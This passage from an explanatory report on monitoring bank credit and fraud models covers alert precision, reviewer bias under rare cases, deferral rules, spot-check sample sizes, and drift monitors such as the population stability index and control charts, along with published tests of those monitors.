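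Model alerts follow the same arithmetic. Suppose the nightly comparison of score bands raises a false alert on 5% of ordinary nights, or about 18 times a year. If the model fails on two nights a year and the monitor detects 90% of failures, fewer than one in ten alerts is true. A bank with 200 such models would receive about 3,600 false alerts a year.

For any single payment, the absence of an alert is much more reliable than an alert. Only 100 of the 979,120 payments without an alert are suspicious, about one in 9,800, but those 100 are a tenth of all the suspicious payments.

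The formula is exact, but a bank can only estimate its inputs. The bank never learns about fraud that nobody reports, so its estimate of the base rate is probably too low. It measures sensitivity on the frauds it knows about, which are likely easier to detect. Fraudsters also change their methods when the bank blocks them, so sensitivity may change after the bank measures it.

### What a team of analysts catches

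Analysts also have to read the alerts and recognise the true ones. If they read all 20,880 alerts and recognise 80% of the 900 true ones, the bank catches 720 of the 1,000 suspicious payments, or 72%. If they can read only 10,000 alerts, picked at random, they will see about 431 true ones and recognise about 345, so the bank catches about 34%.

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alerts, but calculating the effect on sensitivity requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual assumption, from signal detection theory, is that scores for harmless and suspicious payments follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for suspicious payments centred higher. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime") and measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of payment. The position of the threshold, often called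 the criterion, determines how readily the system raises an alert. Moving the threshold affects both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, but not *d′*.

The fraud model's threshold lies 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve and 1.28 below the centre of the suspicious one, so its *d′* is about 3.3. If *d′* stays constant, other thresholds give the following results.

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Caught if analysts read every alert | Caught if they read at most 10,000, at random |
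|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 597 | 999 | 37% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 776 | 4,995 | 13% | 62% | 62% |
| 2% | 90% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 72% | 34% |
| 5% | 95% | 955 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 76% | 15% |

With unlimited staff, a looser threshold always catches more. But if the team can read only 10,000 alerts a day, loosening the threshold from a 2% to a 5% false alarm rate cuts the catch by more than half, because it adds nearly 30,000 false alerts to the pool the team picks from. If analysts read the 10,000 payments with the highest scores instead of picking alerts at random, the effective false alarm rate is about 0.9% and the bank catches 67%, almost twice as much with the same model and staff.

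The best threshold also depends on costs. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard rule in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), which sets the threshold at the score where the evidence that a case is suspicious is just strong enough to outweigh both the rarity of suspicious cases and the relative cost of a false alarm. Under this rule, a 2% false alarm rate is right for the payments only if missing one suspicious payment costs as much as about 276 needless alerts. For a bank that spends €5 on each alert, that means losing about €1,380 on each miss.

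Real scores seldom follow bell curves exactly, and the fit tends to be worst in the tails, where a fraud model's threshold lies. The table therefore shows the direction of each effect more reliably than its size. It also assumes, probably wrongly, that analysts recognise 80% of true alerts whether those make up 37% of their queue or 1.9%.

### Why rare cases make reviewers reluctant

Signal detection theory applies to the analyst as well as to the model. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who oversee AI, by separating how well they detect errors from how readily they report them. They extend it to unfair outputs, though someone must first choose a standard of fairness to define what counts as an error.

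Suppose an analyst with a *d′* of 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half the alerts are true, the best criterion is midway between the two curves, and the analyst recognises 84% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 16% of the false ones. If only 4.3% are true, false alerts outnumber true ones by 22 to 1, and the best criterion rises to the point where the evidence for fraud is 22 times as strong as the evidence against it. The same analyst then recognises only 29% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms about 0.5% of the false ones.

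Becoming more reluctant to flag cases as fraud gets rarer is the best policy if both kinds of mistake matter equally. If a missed fraud costs 22 times as much as a needless freeze, the best criterion is back at the midpoint. An analyst who grows more reluctant may therefore be responding sensibly to the odds but ignoring the costs, which fall on the bank or the customer.

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag, show the same shift. When targets fell from 50% to 1% of cases in an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard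 deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers.

The shift may be smaller than reported, because small studies found larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. In most of the studies, targets made up 2% to 5% of cases, a range that includes the bank's 4.3%. Far fewer studies tested rates below 1%, and reading a payment record is a different task from searching an image.

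People who were told after each case whether they were right shifted more than people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. A fraud analyst who phones customers all day and hears that the payment was genuine gets the same kind of feedback.

Adding test cases to the queue should in theory counteract the low-prevalence effect, because it raises the share of true cases the reviewer sees, but results have been mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cancers among mammograms led to no more cancers being detected than having two people read each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study from January 2026, describes the effect as stubborn.

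When reviewers cannot check an alert, their best strategy is to respond to every alert or to none. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Many people instead respond to about 75% of alarms, which is right only 62.5% of the time if they choose at random. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people that varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. When participants could not check alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. Giving them data to check against greatly reduced the number of unanswered alarms, even when checking took more effort, though a heavier workload changed how they responded.

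Fewer false alerts are not always better, however. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots steer while an imperfect alarm warned of nearby aircraft. With four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less readily than with equal numbers of each, but they were more accurate and steered better. Slightly more than half of the aircraft in that simulation were real conflicts, so about 72% of the alarms were still true. A bank where only 4.3% of alerts are true can take little reassurance from this result.

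### An alarm and a person in series

The simplest way to estimate the combined sensitivity of the model and the analyst is to multiply their rates. The model flags 90% of suspicious payments and the analyst recognises 80% of those, so together they catch 72%. The same calculation applies to false alerts. If the analyst wrongly confirms 5% of them, 999 remain alongside 720 true ones, and precision rises from 4.3% to 42%. An analyst who sees just the flagged payments can only remove alerts, so a second stage of this kind raises precision but lowers sensitivity.

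Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a more complex arrangement, in which a person receives the alarm and can also look at the underlying data, as an operator in a power plant control room does. They treated the person and the alarm as two detectors with noisy and partly overlapping information. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the pair, and that large gains are possible if designers take the operator's workload into account. The bank's table contains a simple example. A team that reads the top 10,000 alerts does best with a false alarm rate of about 0.9%, whatever setting the model's developers would choose without the team.

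Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most a second detector can add. When the alarm and the person each have a *d′* of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. On an even mix of true and harmless cases, the pair would be right 74% of the time, up from 69% for either alone. When the alarm has a *d′* of 2 and the person a *d′* of 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, which makes it right 85% of the time, compared with 84% for the alarm alone. These limits assume that the person gives the alarm exactly the weight it deserves and has information independent of the alarm's. In practice, they note, the two often share information, which lowers the gain.

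Their worked example also helps explain errors of omission. The person and the alarm each have a *d′* of 1, and a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. Working alone, the person would detect 88% of true events. With the alarm, the best policy is to accept weaker evidence when it sounds and require stronger evidence when it is silent. The person then detects 97% of the events that the alarm announces but only 57% of those it misses. Overall detection stays at 88%, and the benefit comes entirely from fewer false alarms. So even an ideal user misses more of the unannounced events than they would without an alarm. This does not justify the omissions by students in Skitka's flight simulation, because their gauges were always correct.

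Real users tend to give accurate alarms too little weight and useless ones too much, according to the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed. As a result, a user and an alarm together can do worse than the better of the two alone. For example, an underwriter who often overrules a score that is more accurate than their own judgement makes the bank's lending worse, and the bank would do better to leave the decision to the score.

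A person can also make no mistakes and still contribute nothing to the outcome. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy worker who receives an alert when a milk container is ready for cleaning. The alert is so much more accurate than the worker's judgment that the best policy is always to follow it, even when the worker suspects it is wrong. The worker's responsibility, as measured in the paper, is then zero because the alert alone determines the outcome.

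### Errors that the model and the reviewer share

Multiplying a model's error rate by a reviewer's overall error rate is valid only if their errors are independent. Otherwise, the second number must be the reviewer's miss rate on cases the model got wrong, when the reviewer can see the model's answer. Suppose a loan model decides 5% of cases wrongly. If the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all cases go out wrong (0.05 × 0.20). If the reviewer follows the wrong advice 70% of the time, 3.5% do. Measured rates of following wrong advice come from laboratory experiments and vary with the task.

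The reviewer also overturns some correct decisions. If they overturn 3% of the 95% that the model gets right, they add 2.85 percentage points of error. The total error rate is then 3.85% with the independent reviewer and 6.35% with the deferential one, compared with 5% for the model without review.

Hiding the score until the reviewer has formed an opinion would reduce deference, but the model and the reviewer could still make the same errors because they read the same file. Suppose one application in ten includes a forged payslip, and the model gets half of these wrong and none of the others, which gives the same 5% error rate. Suppose also that the reviewer misses 65% of errors in files with forged payslips and 15% of errors elsewhere, an average of 20% over all files. If the bank planted errors at random to test the reviewer, it would measure that 20% and conclude that 1% of cases end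 in an uncaught error. But the model's errors are all in the forged files, where the reviewer misses 65%, so the true figure is 3.25%, even without any deference. A more realistic test would plant errors of the kinds the model actually makes, as far as the bank knows them. An independent source, such as a phone call to the employer, would help more than a second reading of the same payslip.

### Which cases to send to a person

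C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for referring doubtful cases in 1957. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of *c*, the expected loss from choosing the likeliest answer is the chance that it is wrong, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigns it. The model should refer the case when that chance exceeds *c*. With two possible answers and *c* = 0.2, it decides when one answer has a probability above 80% and otherwise refers the case. The exact probability matters only near the cut-offs. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

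The same reasoning applies to a bank, whose errors have unequal costs. Granting a loan automatically loses €4,500 with probability *p*, and refusing it automatically gives up €500 with probability 1 − *p*. If an underwriter costs €90 a file and never errs, referral is cheaper than granting automatically when 4,500*p* exceeds 90, or *p* is above 2%. It is cheaper than refusing automatically when 500(1 − *p*) exceeds 90, or *p* is below 82%. A perfect underwriter should therefore read every file with *p* between 2% and 82%.

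Chow's rule also assumes that the expert is always right, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies it as that special case of referral. Suppose instead that the underwriter grants loans to 85% of the applicants who would repay and to 40% of those who would default. A referral is then worth 0.85 × 500(1 − *p*) − 0.40 × 4,500*p* − 90 euros. This beats automatic approval only when *p* is above about 6%, and automatic refusal only when *p* is below about 15%. The bank in the running example uses these two cut-offs, so its middle band would suit an underwriter who makes this many mistakes.

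Work on "learning to defer", which goes back to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, takes the expert's mistakes into account when deciding which cases to refer. In its simplest form, the system refers a case when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The model therefore keeps a case it is 60% sure of if the expert is right on only half of such cases, but the expert gets a case the model is 90% sure of if the expert is right on 95% of them. The system learns these chances from past cases where both the expert's answer and the truth are known, a record that has gaps for loans because of selective labels.

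Most of this work assumes that an expert's accuracy stays constant through the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases to the expert when accuracy falls. It beat standard methods on image recognition, chest X-rays and hate speech, in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted over time. A bank would struggle to use it for loans, because loan outcomes arrive too late to show whether an underwriter's accuracy has dropped that day.

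All of these rules depend on the model's probabilities being roughly right. Chow's rule compares costs using the true chance of default, but the bank has only the model's estimate of it. If the model gives applicants with forged payslips a 2% chance of default but 30% of them default, the bank loses an average of €1,000 on each of these loans and refers none of them. The rule refers only applications with uncertain estimates, so it misses the model's confident errors. Learning to defer doesn't fix this if the forgeries are new, because the past cases it learned from did not include them.

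A broken input can affect every file in the same way. If incomes arrive in cents instead of euros, every score may fall below 6%, and no files would then go to the underwriters even though the scores are wrong. A sudden fall in referrals is therefore worth its own model alert, though that alert would not reveal a small group of forgers.

To find confident errors, someone has to look at cases that nothing flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food aid, where AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target using AI-flagged cases alone. Flagging all of them raised this to 21, but still missed the types of error that the AI could not detect. Combining the flags with ordinary review, which also includes unflagged cases,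 brought 25 jurisdictions to the target even at the 60% rate.

### How many random checks reveal a rise in errors

Random spot checks avoid the referral problem because the model's confidence has no influence on which files staff read. Their weakness is the number of files needed. Suppose a model normally decides 1% of cases wrongly and the bank wants to know if this has risen to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alert (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (the power). The normal approximation, which treats the count of errors as following a bell curve, gives the sample size:

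*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is 1%, *p*₁ is 2%, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% and 80%, which gives a sample of about 800 files. If nothing had changed, the bank would expect 8 errors in that sample. It should raise an alert at 13 or more. At an error rate of 2%, it would expect 16 errors and would find at least 13 about 80% of the time. The approximation is rough for such small counts, and the exact chance of a false alert is nearer 6%. Testing for a change in either direction would take nearly 1,000 files.

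This assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they spot only 30%, the visible error rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the same formula gives about 2,700 files. At 50 files a day, the bank would need 16 working days in the first case and 54 in the second, during which the model would keep making decisions. The formula also assumes that the 30% stays constant. If checkers became more reluctant to report errors as errors became rarer, or more careful after an incident, the number of errors found would change even if the model did not.

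Repeating the test adds false alerts, as with the nightly monitor. A bank that runs it every month at the 5% level should expect a false alert about every 20 months.

Errors concentrated in one group are easier to find if the bank knows which group. Suppose the self-employed are a tenth of applicants and their error rate jumps from 1% to 11%. The overall rate rises from 1% to 2%, so the bank would still need a general sample of about 800 files to detect the change, but a sample of 30 self-employed applicants would be enough. If the bank raised an alert whenever it found two or more errors among those 30, it would have about a 4% chance of a false alert and an 86% chance of detecting the jump. If it instead drew 30 files from each of 20 groups, it would read 600 files and could find a jump in any of them. However, with 20 tests at 4% each, it would also have about an even chance of at least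 one false alert.

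## Tests of automatic monitors on known model failures

Spot checks take staff time for every file, so a bank that wants to follow all of a model's scores needs software. The Financial Stability Board recommends ongoing monitoring in proportion to the risk but leaves the choice of monitor to firms. Most monitors compare data on recent cases with data from a period when the model worked well. Some need only the inputs and scores and can raise an alert the same day, while others have to wait for outcomes.

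### Monitors of inputs and scores

The simplest monitor checks incoming data against fixed rules. An application with no income, an applicant aged 212 or a nightly file with half the usual number of rows triggers an alert. These rules take little effort and catch many broken data feeds within minutes, but they miss wrong values that are plausible. If a feed delivers incomes in cents, a monthly income of €3,000 arrives as 300,000, and a rule catches it only if its upper limit is lower than that. In 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders wrong but plausible scores after a coding error.

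Monitors of whole distributions can catch some of these errors. In finance the most common is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share now, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

In the population stability index, a band whose share has not changed adds zero, and a band that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount. Suppose that at launch 50% of a bank's loans fell in the low-risk score band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the high-risk band, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band adds (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50), or 0.022. The middle band adds nothing, and the high band adds 0.041, so the index is 0.063. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, gives the customary reading, in which a change is very slight below 0.1, minor from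 0.1 to 0.2, and significant above 0.2. The bank would get no warning, although the share of high-risk loans has risen by half.

If 2%, 5% and 12% of the loans in the three bands default, the new mix raises expected defaults from 4.9% to 5.9%. The scores already reflect that rise. If the mix instead stays at 50/30/20 but the default rate doubles in every band, to 4%, 10% and 24%, expected defaults rise from 4.9% to 9.8%. With the gains and losses from the earlier loan example, the average profit per loan falls from €255 to €10. The index stays at zero because no band's share has changed.

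The customary limits for the population stability index are rules of thumb that vary. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses 0.25. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a statistical test instead, because fixed limits come with no error rates. It also notes that a single small band can dominate the index. For example, a band that grows from 0.5% of cases to 8% adds 0.21 to the index, which is above the customary limit of 0.2 even if the other bands hardly change.

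The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't use bands. For every possible score, it compares the share of cases at or below that score in the two periods and takes the largest gap. In the first example the gap is at least ten percentage points, because the low band held 50% of loans at launch and holds 40% now. With a large reference sample and a 5% significance level, a gap is significant if it exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. A ten-point gap is therefore significant from about 185 cases, but with 10,000 cases a gap of 1.4 points is enough. A large bank will therefore get alerts about shifts that make no practical difference. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

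### Monitors that need outcomes

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process starts producing more faulty parts. One type, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), keeps a running total that rises with every bad outcome, falls with every good one and never drops below zero. It raises an alert when the total passes a limit. To detect a rise in loan defaults from 4.9% to 9.8%, the standard choice is to add ln(9.8/4.9), or 0.69, for each default and subtract ln(95.1/90.2), or 0.053, for each repaid loan. At the normal default rate, the total tends to fall back to zero. At the doubled rate, it climbs by about 0.02 per loan on average. The chart counts only loans whose outcomes the bank already knows. With a limit of 5, it raises an alert after roughly 200 loans at the doubled rate, and gives a false alert about once in 10,000 loans at the normal rate. *Clinical artificial intelligence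 quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed that hospitals apply quality-control methods of this kind to their clinical models.

A calibration check compares predicted with observed rates. If a model predicts a 5% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 50 should default. If 100 do, the difference is about seven standard deviations, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

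Running the same check within subgroups can find errors that don't show up in the totals. Suppose the model predicts that 40 of 500 self-employed borrowers (8%) will default, and only 25 do. That is 2.5 standard deviations below the prediction, enough to justify a closer look. But if the bank checks all 5,000 of its borrowers together, the same 15 missing defaults amount to only about one standard deviation, which wouldn't stand out. A subgroup check works only for groups that the bank records and thinks to examine.

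### Accuracy estimates and second models

Several methods estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gives an approved borrower a 3% chance of default, the approval has a 3% chance of being a mistake, and the average over all approvals is the estimated error rate. This estimate is right only while the probabilities are right. In the example with doubled default rates, it would still be 4.9%. Banks most need such estimates when concept drift sets in, but Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that they typically overstate performance then.

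The Hui-Walter method estimates the error rates of two models from their outputs on two populations. It has six unknowns: two error rates for each model and a base rate for each population. Counting how often the models agree on yes, agree on no, or disagree in either direction gives three independent numbers per population, enough to solve for all six. The method assumes that the two models err independently and that their error rates are the same in both populations. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested it on data with known answers. On one dataset, the intervals for the error rates contained the true values, but those for the base rates did not. On US census records of income, the true error rates fell outside all the intervals.

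A simpler use of a second model is to count how often it disagrees with the first. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a brain-bleed detector that software checks against five independent models. When the models disagree on a scan, the radiologist knows to examine it more closely, so this is one of the few monitors that can help with an isolated error. It is much less useful if the second model was trained on the same old records as the first, because both will miss the same change.

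The table lists what each monitor can detect in principle. "Late" means that the monitor can detect the failure once outcomes arrive. The table leaves out activity that never reaches the model, which none of these monitors can detect.

| Monitor | Isolated error | Error against a group | Broken input | Input drift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for missing or impossible values | Only if a value breaks a rule | No | Yes, if values break a rule | No | No |
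| Stability index, Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | No | No | Yes, if many records change | Yes | Only if inputs change too |
| Control chart on outcomes | No | Late, if the group is large | Late | Late, if errors rise | Late |
| Calibration by band and group | No | Late, for groups on record | Late | Late, if errors rise | Late |
| Accuracy estimated from the model's scores | No | No | Sometimes | Partly | No |
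| Second model | Sometimes | If it treats the group correctly | If it uses other data | Often | If it learned from newer or different data |

### Tests on images and hospital records

Researchers test monitors by taking data on which a model works, changing the data in a known way and counting the alerts. An early example, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), used handwritten digits and small photographs, and added noise, rotated the images or removed most examples of one kind. The best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the model's output scores. Across all the changes, it detected 19% with 10 new images, 51% with 200, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

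Detection rates varied widely around the averages. With 1,000 images, the method detected strong rotations and zooms 97% of the time, but it detected faint noise only 10% of the time even with 10,000. Detection also fell when fewer of the images were affected. With 200 images, it was 70% when all of them had changed and 28% when only a tenth had. A bank would probably have similar trouble detecting a fault that affects only the self-employed, if they are a tenth of its applicants.

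The monitor also raised an alert on the original, unaltered digits because the people who wrote the test digits formed their sixes slightly differently. The difference was real but harmless. Rabanser and colleagues suggested sorting harmful from harmless shifts by having a person label the cases least like the old data, which takes a hundredth or even a thousandth of the labels a full test needs. This suits X-rays, which a radiologist can label the same day, but not new loans, because a lender can't look up whether a new borrower will repay.

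*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the disease arrived, from a hospital group in Ontario, and a model that looks for 14 conditions. The model's average accuracy barely changed during the first wave. A monitor that combined image features with the model's outputs detected both the start and the end of the wave, though with a delay. The steady accuracy was not reassuring, because it covered only 14 established conditions while the hospitals were dealing with a new disease.

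The same study artificially varied the mix of patients. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alert, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Alerts also depended on sample size. When they raised the share of men, samples of 500 images never triggered an alert, however large the increase, while samples of 4,000 triggered one at a 40% increase. A small clinic could need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

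An alert about a change does not show that the change is harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, distinguished change from harm by testing two monitors on chest X-rays altered in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. One monitor tracked the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and the other tracked the network's output scores. With 200 images at a time, the first raised an alert on 97% of the alterations and the second on 52%. On unaltered images, both gave false alarms 3% to 7% of the time.

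The researchers then altered the internal numbers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. The first monitor raised an alert in all six trials, and the second in none. A bank that retrained its model after every alert from the first monitor would sometimes do so when the model's answers had not changed.

Shifts in the average predicted probability were the best guide to whether the probabilities had got worse, but the internal numbers were a better guide to whether the model had become worse at ranking patients. Lenders need both accurate probabilities and accurate rankings, because they have to set the right threshold and put applicants in the right order. The study's two main models fell short of its own quality standard, but two others that met it reproduced the result for internal changes that don't change the outputs.

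In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to build a monitor that raises an alert only for harmful shifts. Their method uses the training data to derive many slightly different versions of the model's last layer, all reasonable given what the model learned. It then measures how strongly these versions can disagree with the model on new cases, and raises an alert if they can disagree more than they could on familiar cases. The versions should agree wherever the training data determined the answer, even if the inputs have shifted.

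With false alarms capped at 10%, the method detected 99% of harmful shifts on tissue slides from other hospitals when it had 50 samples. On heart disease records it detected 69%, though results varied widely between runs, while an ordinary classifier trained to tell old data from new detected 98%. The strongest result came from hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 stayed about as accurate on later patients, and the monitor seldom raised an alert. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was clearly less accurate on older ones, and all the methods, including the simple ones, detected the shift. These results suggest that the method's main advantage is fewer false alerts. The method also assumes that the old relationship between inputs and outcomes still holds, so it would not detect a doubling of default rates among borrowers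 similar to those in the training data.

### Tests on credit and fraud data

Solozobov tested monitors on 1,370,742 loans that the American online lender Lending Club granted between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. The monitors tracked the stability index of the scores, that of the inputs, and two measures of how certain the scores were. Adding random noise to three inputs, including income, raised the input index by as much as 1.84 above its undisturbed value. Reversing the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans, with the inputs left alone, did not change any monitor's reading in any year. This result was guaranteed because the monitors never use outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software.

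The undisturbed loans are more informative. The combined rating of the monitors reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there until 2018. Over that period the share of loans that defaulted rose from 15% to a peak of 27% in 2017, but the index of the scores peaked at 1.03 in 2013, when 16% defaulted, and had fallen to 0.82 by 2017. As a measure of danger, the index therefore peaked four years too early. An alert that stays on for eight years also can't signal a new problem. Even heavy noise in the inputs changed the combined rating in only one year, 2011. The test exaggerates the difficulty, because a bank would normally retrain its model and reset the reference year. A rising default rate also does not by itself show that a model is wrong.

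*CredWise* (2026) also measured the index on past loans, comparing 2017 and 2018 with the decade before. The index for the share of their credit limit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 to 0.33 in a single year, from the first warning threshold to well above the last. The index for income stayed below 0.01. A bank can use these results to decide where to start looking, but *CredWise* notes that the shift alone does not establish that the model got worse.

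Solozobov's fraud test used 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent, over 182 days. Adding noise to three of the 52 inputs produced a detection in every monthly window. When Solozobov relabelled frauds as legitimate, so that recorded fraud fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, the monitor's readings were identical to those for the original data. A detection meant that the combined reading differed by more than 0.05 from the reading on the same purchases without noise. A bank has no noise-free copy of its current payments to compare with, so the perfect score for noise may not hold in practice.

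### False alerts from common monitors

The stability index can raise alerts when the data have not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches for 30 days from one fixed set of US census records, so every alert was false. With 50 records a day, the index passed 0.2 on all 30 days. With 100 records it passed 0.2 on 29 days, with 200 on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more on none.

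The formula explains much of this. With ten bands and no real change, random variation alone gives the index an average value of about 9/*n* for a batch of *n* records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just under the limit, and any of the 14 inputs in Singh's data could exceed it. A small lender that compares fifty applications a night with last year's will get an alert nearly every morning, and its staff will soon ignore the alerts. Weekly batches would help but would delay alerts by a few days.

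The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did much better in Singh's experiment, with fewer than one false alert in 30 days at every batch size. It also detected an artificial shift of 20 years in people's ages on up to 90% of days. The false alert counts look too low, because a single test at the 5% level should give a false alert on about 1.5 days in 30. Singh also concludes that a stricter limit, adjusted for testing many inputs at once, greatly reduces false alerts, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The finding about the stability index is more reliable, since it agrees with the arithmetic.

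Monitors that track errors directly can also give false alarms or miss changes. *What Changed?* (2026) tested four established ones on artificial data streams in which the researchers controlled when the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed. Two gave false alarms on unchanging data at every setting. A third avoided false alarms only at a setting where it missed every change in one standard stream, and the fourth missed 60% of the changes in that stream. The paper's own monitor gave no false alarms and missed no changes, but the researchers chose the test streams themselves.

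### Late outcomes in lending

Even a perfect error monitor can't detect a failure until errors appear. Conventional credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next eight quarters, according to *Credit Scores* (2024). If default rates double in January 2027, a bank won't have full outcomes for that month's loans until early 2029. The control chart described above needs only about 200 of those outcomes, but a bank that grants 100 loans a day will have made about 73,000 more loans by then.

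*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured how delays in receiving outcomes affect the monitoring of a model of mental health outcomes. As the researchers gradually changed the data, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that work without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate outcomes could detect the drop. With outcomes a week late, its alerts came several steps behind, and with outcomes a month late, it raised none. The simulation covered only about 34 days, which left the monitor almost no time to react after a one-month delay, so the result is better evidence of how long a model can run unchecked than of how well the monitor works.

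Tests can also understate the harm caused by delayed outcomes. An earlier version of *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public data on credit defaults, let models score the same applicant repeatedly until the outcome arrived, and gave them details of applicants who had not yet applied. The final score therefore usually came from a model that had learned from almost every earlier loan, an advantage no lender has. The benchmark now scores each applicant once, on arrival, with a model that has learned only from outcomes already due.

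The usual remedy is to track an early proxy, a sign that appears long before the outcome. A lender can count the borrowers who are 30 days behind on payments three months into the loan. If that share doubles from its normal 1% to 2%, the sample-size formula for spot checks gives about 800 loans to detect the change. At 100 loans a day, the lender would know in a little over three months instead of two years.

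The proxy fails if borrowers get into trouble slowly. When interest rates rise, some people will pay from savings for a year before they default, so the three-month figure will look normal. Lenders can also distort it, for example by offering payment holidays. An early proxy gives good warning of fraudulent applications and of customers who could never afford the loan, but poorer warning of household finances that worsen gradually.

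Fraud teams can also make estimates from outcomes that have partly arrived. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) uses incomplete records of chargebacks, which are refunds of disputed card payments, to forecast conditions in the next period. If 40% of a month's disputes usually arrive within 30 days and 60 have arrived by then, the bank can expect about 150 in total. The estimate is too low if thieves turn to cardholders who take longer to notice, such as those who rarely read their statements.

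### Outcomes the bank never observes

Waiting for repayment data does not reveal errors about refused applicants, because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. Suppose a model begins to rate self-employed applicants as much riskier than they are, and the bank refuses them. The applicants it still accepts repay as well as before, so every monitor that uses outcomes shows no problem, and the share of defaults may even fall.

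Fraud data have a similar gap. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators have time to check only some alerts. The bank learns of fraud in the remaining payments only if customers report it.

In a random holdout, the bank grants loans to a small random sample of the applicants it would have refused and records what happens. Suppose the model gives these applicants an average default probability of 25%. At that rate, with the costs used earlier, each loan loses €750 on average, so a sample of 400 costs about €300,000. The sample would measure the true default rate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to reveal the model's error if the rate were actually 12%. It would also show whether underwriters were right to refuse these applicants, which no other record can show.

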